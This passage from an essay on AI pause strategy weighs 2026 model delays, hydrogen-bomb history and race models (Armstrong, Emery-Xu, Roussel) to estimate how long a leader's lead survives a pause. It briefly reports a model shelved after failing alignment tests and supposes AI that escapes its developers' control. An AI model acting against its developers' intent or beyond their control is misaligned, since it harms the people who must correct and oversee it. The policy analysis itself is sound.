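A Chinese model matched the achievement once, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, but was still far behind the best American models on average. Anthropic had kept selling other Claude models and released Fable 5 during that time, so Chinese developers had plenty of strong American models to learn from. They also knew that such attacks were possible, much as Soviet designers had learned from the size of American explosions that a two-stage bomb could work. Withholding Mythos Preview probably gave defenders a few useful months, as intended, but there is no sign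 that it slowed other developers.

Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned for a new model.

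Chinese developers did not catch up during that time. The best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by one point in the weeks before 8 December, and Z.AI missed its date for GLM-5.5. But that delay had other causes, and nothing suggests that any Chinese company slowed down because OpenAI had. Anthropic had the top model on the index by December, but this does not show that it profited from OpenAI's caution, because Fable 5 seems to have been ahead of OpenAI's best model in July as well. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model that autumn, but gave its own reasons.

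A national pause could slow Chinese developers far more than one company's decision to withhold a model. When a single company holds back, Chinese developers can turn to its competitors. The American agencies accused them of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four different companies. A national pause would stop new models from all four at once, so these two cases don't show that it would fail to slow China.

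The cases also do not show that a national pause on training would preserve the American lead, even though no Chinese company overtook the Americans. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers but had already trained it, and could still apply what it had learned to GPT-6.2. The other American companies went on releasing models. A national pause would stop most of this progress, and Chinese developers would be chasing American models that had largely stopped improving.

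The delays were also too short to provide much evidence. Moonshot normally takes about six months between major releases, so what OpenAI did in late September would have had little effect on a model Moonshot released in November. If an American pause did slow Moonshot, the effect would probably appear only in the model after that, and OpenAI had resumed long before then.

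## What the hydrogen bomb case can and cannot teach about an AI pause

The American delays of 2026 were too short to show how rivals would respond to a long pause, so people who argue about one often turn to nuclear history, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* treats the hydrogen bomb as a missed chance, arguing that the United States should have worked with its deepest antagonists to control nuclear weapons instead of starting a vast arms race. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) begins with Eisenhower's warning in December 1953 that the Soviet Union had ended the American atomic monopoly, and concludes that the United States needs clear federal rules on AI to secure its leadership.

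The claim about a missed chance is weak, because Stalin would very probably have refused joint control. The case for leadership also has a problem, because American leadership did not stop the Soviet Union from building the fission bomb or the hydrogen bomb.

### Mistaken races and other nuclear lessons

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when American experts joined a race their rival was not running. The scientists of the Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but Hitler decided against a full programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. That year it found four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks these mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five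 years. He worries that AI researchers will one day support a crash American project to beat a Chinese one that does not exist.

Some readers objected that Belfield had picked cases to suit his point. Christian Ruhl, his co-author on *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, warned of hindsight and named thermonuclear weapons as a race that people had judged correctly or even underestimated. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale, not claiming that such mistakes are typical.

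The hydrogen bomb case supports both men. Washington was right that Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb, but Moscow enlarged its effort in 1948 in response to American progress that was mostly imaginary. The models that Chinese companies release show that they are competing in AI, but it is much less clear whether anyone in China is racing towards superintelligence.

Belfield also noticed that correct information did little to slow a race once it had begun. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, and the United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961. This is a reason to pause before a crash programme starts.

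The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the Cold War to argue for AI arms control now. He writes that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, but that China should want to talk while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to an American attack. The history he draws on undercuts this argument, since the Soviet Union was more exposed in 1946 and still rejected the American plan. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal that might appeal more to the side that is behind, which would give up one technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries.

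Other writers think the whole comparison is misleading. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences matter more than the similarities, because tens of firms and countries develop AI, and recommends norms of behaviour over attempts to lock the technology down. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the analogy inflates hopes of controlling its spread. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. The objection has also been made in China, where the title of a 2025 article from Peking University, *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, calls the nuclear analogy a trap.

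Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. She makes a limited case for the comparison, that it supplies a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires the two technologies to be alike. Her case seems right, and most of the objections apply better to copying nuclear institutions than to learning from nuclear history. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks even a nuclear-style regime may fit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that someone can monitor. Training a frontier model may meet those conditions, but a model that anyone can download does not.

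The hydrogen bomb case can supply terms for discussing an AI pause, but an argument for or against a pause depends on how a rival would behave. One case cannot settle that, and the differences between the hydrogen bomb and AI do not all favour the same side.

### Where the two cases differ

| Feature | Hydrogen bomb in 1950 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on the case for pausing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
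| Rivals | One | Several American companies and dozens of Chinese ones | Weakens it, most of all for a company |
| Control | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mixed |
| What outsiders can see | Large tests, but not design work | Released models, but not internal ones | Mostly weakens it |
| Reserve | About 70 American warheads for each Soviet one | Existing models and chips, and a country's other weapons | Weakens it |
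| Growth of a lead | Having the bomb did little to speed up further research | AI speeds up AI research | Weakens the case for a long pause |
| Danger to the builder | Small unless somebody used the weapon | Possibly catastrophic | Strengthens it |

By not testing a two-stage bomb, the United States could have withheld the proof that the design worked. A single AI company cannot withhold such proof for long, because a competitor will probably demonstrate the same thing within months. A national pause would put the United States closer to its position in 1950, because the leading developers are all American.

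Truman could start or stop the American programme with one order. A president who wanted an AI pause would need a law or the cooperation of several companies. A private company that pauses can lose customers, but it can pause without persuading a president, and its staff have some influence. The scientists of 1949 could only advise or resign, and few resigned. Belfield reports that Daniel Ellsberg believed his own father, who designed factories, was the only person to leave the hydrogen bomb programme.

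Fermi and Rabi relied on the fact that nobody could be confident a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one. An AI developer can train a model, test it and use it for research without showing it to anyone. Outsiders can study a released model far more closely than Americans could study a Soviet bomb from its debris, so the difficulty is detecting what developers don't release. Hatz cites one analyst, Baker, who thinks inspectors could manage by concentrating on chips, and Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

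For a country, perhaps the most serious question is whether it would have a reserve. A fission bomb could still destroy a city after the other side had a hydrogen bomb. An older AI model may be of little use against a newer one, especially in hacking, where (in an argument Ferguson quotes) an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to fix them all. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons, but they would lose much of their value as a reserve if advanced AI made a good enough defence against them possible. According to *Please don't win the AI race*, deterrence held in the Cold War only because neither side had such a defence, so even a backward Soviet arsenal could destroy America's large cities. A company's reserve is its income from existing models, which shrinks as competitors improve.

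The last difference in the table favours a pause. The hydrogen bomb endangered the United States mainly because of what the Soviet Union might do with one. An AI system that its developers cannot control could harm them even if they had no enemy. The leader may therefore gain some safety by holding back even if nobody follows. A rival that believes in the danger also has a selfish reason to hold back, which Stalin lacked.

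### How long a lead would last

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival would need L months at normal speed to reach the leader's present position. If the leader stops completely and the rival continues at a fraction v of its normal speed, then

time until the lead is gone = L ÷ v

A lead of six months is a reasonable figure to start with. It is near the middle of the measured American lead for most of 2026, and Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model in six to 18 months. (The American atomic monopoly, by comparison, lasted roughly four years, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recalls.)

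| Rival's speed during the pause | Lead lasts, at constant speed | Lead lasts, if the rival's speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| v = 0.5 | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| v = 0.25 | 24 months | 11.5 months |

An 18-month lead would triple the figures for constant speed. Ferguson reports that Anthropic wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Someone who wanted a long pause could support the same policy, because a longer lead leaves more time to pause.

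A slowdown uses up a lead more slowly than a halt. If the leader continues at a fraction u of the rival's normal speed and the rival at a fraction v, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (v − u) months. With a six-month lead, a rival at half speed and a leader at quarter speed, the lead lasts 24 months, compared with 12 under a halt. If u is at least as large as v, the leader never loses its lead.

Nobody has measured v for AI, but the hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison. If Soviet designers had needed an extra year to get from the Layer Cake to the two-stage bomb, they would have taken 39 months instead of 27, which makes v about 0.7. At that value, a six-month lead would last less than nine months. Chip controls or sabotage might push v lower for Chinese developers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, much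 as nuclear powers deter one another. But a country that paused and then attacked its rival's data centres would hardly be practising restraint, and it would risk a war. v could also exceed 1 if the rival saw the pause as an opportunity and sped up.

Theft can shrink the lead even if v stays the same. If a stolen model were worth four months of work, the rival would be only two months behind and, at half speed, would catch up in four months. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects key ideas about AI to leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. A stolen model could be worse than a stolen idea because the thief could use it as soon as he had the chips to run it, while the design in Fuchs's papers did not work. The thief would still have to learn how to train the next model.

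Hidden work makes the leader misjudge both its lead and the rival's speed. The leader might believe that it is six months ahead of a rival working at half speed, which would need a year to catch up. If the rival has a secret model only three months behind and has not slowed down, it will catch up in three months.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the rival's own AI speeds up its research. If the rival's speed doubles every D months, the lead lasts D × log₂(1 + 0.69L ÷ (vD)) months. The doubling time of six months is invented, and a shortage of chips might prevent growth that fast. Even so, cutting the rival to a quarter of its speed quadruples the length of the pause if its speed is constant, but only multiplies it by two and a half if its research accelerates.

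Acceleration also makes a lead of the same length matter more. Two developers on the same accelerating path can stay six months apart while the gap between their models' abilities keeps growing. A short delay at the wrong moment could then hurt a country far more than York thought a delay of a few months would have hurt the United States in 1955. But acceleration would also give a developer less time to notice that its own model was out of control, so it supports arguments both for and against a pause.

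### When knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous

The formula takes the rival's speed as given. In a real race, each side also decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a simple game. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

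If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it pauses and loses half its lead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 when the race resumes, and the risk rises to 70 per cent. A pause that produces no safety research can therefore leave everyone worse off. A pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from the technology by more than the closer race increases it.

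Their formulas give these risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams, more enmity and more information generally raise the risk. The effect of information surprised them. Open information can still be safer than private information when enmity and maximum capability are both low. Adding teams that know only their own capability can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal.

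Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, a state whose performance is k ahead wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−mk), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values of m even a tiny lead almost always wins.

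Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information about rivals is more dangerous than private information only when m is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent. Rivals can relax if they discover that they are far apart, but they cut back on safety to win if they discover that they are close. The paper uses the missile gap to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's position, and Sputnik to illustrate the danger of knowing it. The public launch of that Soviet satellite in October 1957 made Eisenhower speed up a programme he had been content to leave slow.

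This is awkward for a conditional pause, which works only if the leader can monitor its rival. Better monitoring lets the leader restart sooner, but it will restart on learning that the race is close. The same is true in York's alternative histories, where Washington would have taken the Layer Cake as a warning and started a crash programme at once. A leader can reduce this danger by resuming while it still has some lead.

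Neither model includes the choice to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for two states seeking superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses is safe but gives up some speed. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues include a case in which the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the leader in that case would win nine times in ten when both states make the same choice, their formulas imply that it should pause, whatever the rival does, once C reaches about 1, when a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. The rival should pause too only when C reaches about 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Between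 those values the rival races, and the leader still does better by pausing, even knowing the risk that it will lose. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it resembles what American opponents of a pause expect from China.

The result changes when the two states are level. Each would then keep to a joint pause once C passed about 1.6, but neither would pause against a racing rival until C reached almost 9. Between those values, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

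The paper calls for some caution because two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. More importantly, a state that "pauses" in the model is only handicapped and can still win the race, and the states choose once and for all. The model therefore cannot show what happens to a leader that stops for a year while its rival's research accelerates.

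People may also behave worse than these formulas assume. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced over at least five rounds and could make unsafe choices that raised their own risk of a setback. Their taste for risk did not fully explain these choices, which also depended on fear of falling behind, the opponent's moves and habits formed early in the game. A leader losing its advantage might feel the same fear. But the setbacks in the game fell on the player who took the risk, and people might choose differently if a disaster struck everyone. The strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a little more reassuring about laggards. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

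### Tests for a pause proposal

A pause can leave little time to find out whether it is working, so anyone who proposes one should be able to say what the pausing side would see if its rival carried on, and how soon. Suppose again that the leader is six months ahead and its rival works at half speed, and that the leader needs two months to learn what the rival is doing and four months to restart. The lead lasts twelve months, so the leader must decide by the eighth month, using evidence from the sixth. If it wants to resume with two months of its lead left, it must decide by the fourth month, using evidence from the second.

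The proposal also has to specify what would end the pause. The scientists who opposed the Super in 1949 left this vague. Both sides should be able to recognise when the condition has been met, which would not have been true of the Layer Cake. Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days end on a date nobody could dispute, but the model may still be unsafe by then. Lifland's condition, that talks have failed and China seems determined to race, is closer to the purpose of his pause but harder to judge. He could make it firmer by naming a result in advance, such as a Chinese model reaching a certain score on a government institute's private tests, though this would miss a model that its developer kept hidden.

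The effect of a pause also depends on which research continues. Bethe's middle course for the hydrogen bomb allowed more theoretical work but no major hardware, and the two were fairly easy to tell apart. In AI, a small safety experiment may also show how to train a stronger model. If a paused company keeps running such experiments, it loses its lead more slowly and keeps its staff, but its rivals have less reason to believe it has paused. Banning all of them would be more convincing but would also stop much of the work the pause was meant to allow. The most practical limit is probably on the size of training runs, since large runs need many chips, which inspectors could in principle count.

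Finally, a rival can still learn from a company that pauses, or take its work. If the company stops training but keeps selling its best model, the rival can copy the model's answers. If it withdraws the model, it loses income, and a thief could still steal the weights or a departing employee could take its methods elsewhere. Before a long pause, a developer would do well to secure its weights and restrict bulk access, because a theft during the pause would shorten it when the developer was least able to absorb the loss.
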